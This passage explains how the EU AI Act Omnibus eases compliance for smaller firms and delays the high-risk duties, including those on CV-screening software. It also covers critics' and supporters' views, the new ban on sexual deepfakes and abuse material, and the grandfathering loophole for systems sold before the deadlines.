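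The Omnibus also makes compliance easier for smaller companies. Under the original Act, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use a simplified quality management system. All small and medium-sized companies now can, so the twelve-person company in Valencia qualifies. Small companies could already use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends that option to somewhat larger companies.

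EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, opposed the deal, arguing in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that it delayed key protections and that the EU should instead have supported the Act with guidance, resources and strong enforcement. A few days after the Omnibus took effect, de la Serna pointed out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (2026) that the Act was reaching its general start date without its main safeguards, including those on AI in employment. Equality and data protection laws still protect job applicants, but the specific duties on CV-screening software will come 16 months late.

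Others thought the delay had been exaggerated. Acerete Hernández (2026), in *El Ómnibus no frena la regulación IA*, compared the reaction to the relief of people who learn that their exam has been moved. The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban applies from 2 December 2026. A law that delays some duties and adds a prohibition within two years is adaptive, as Salazar had asked, whatever one thinks of the changes.

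It would have been unreasonable to penalise a small firm for failing to meet requirements the authorities had not yet explained. But people who apply for jobs in the meantime lose out because of a delay they did not cause.

The new dates also give companies a reason to hurry products to market. A provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private employer could therefore still be buying an exempt CV-screening program in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

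Salazar is not known to have reacted to the Omnibus. Her remarks on missing standards could support the delay, though critics could cite her concern about leaving people unprotected. Her advice to start early is less urgent now, but it still makes sense for a firm that expects to keep improving its software, because the first significant design change after December 2027 would make all the duties apply at once.
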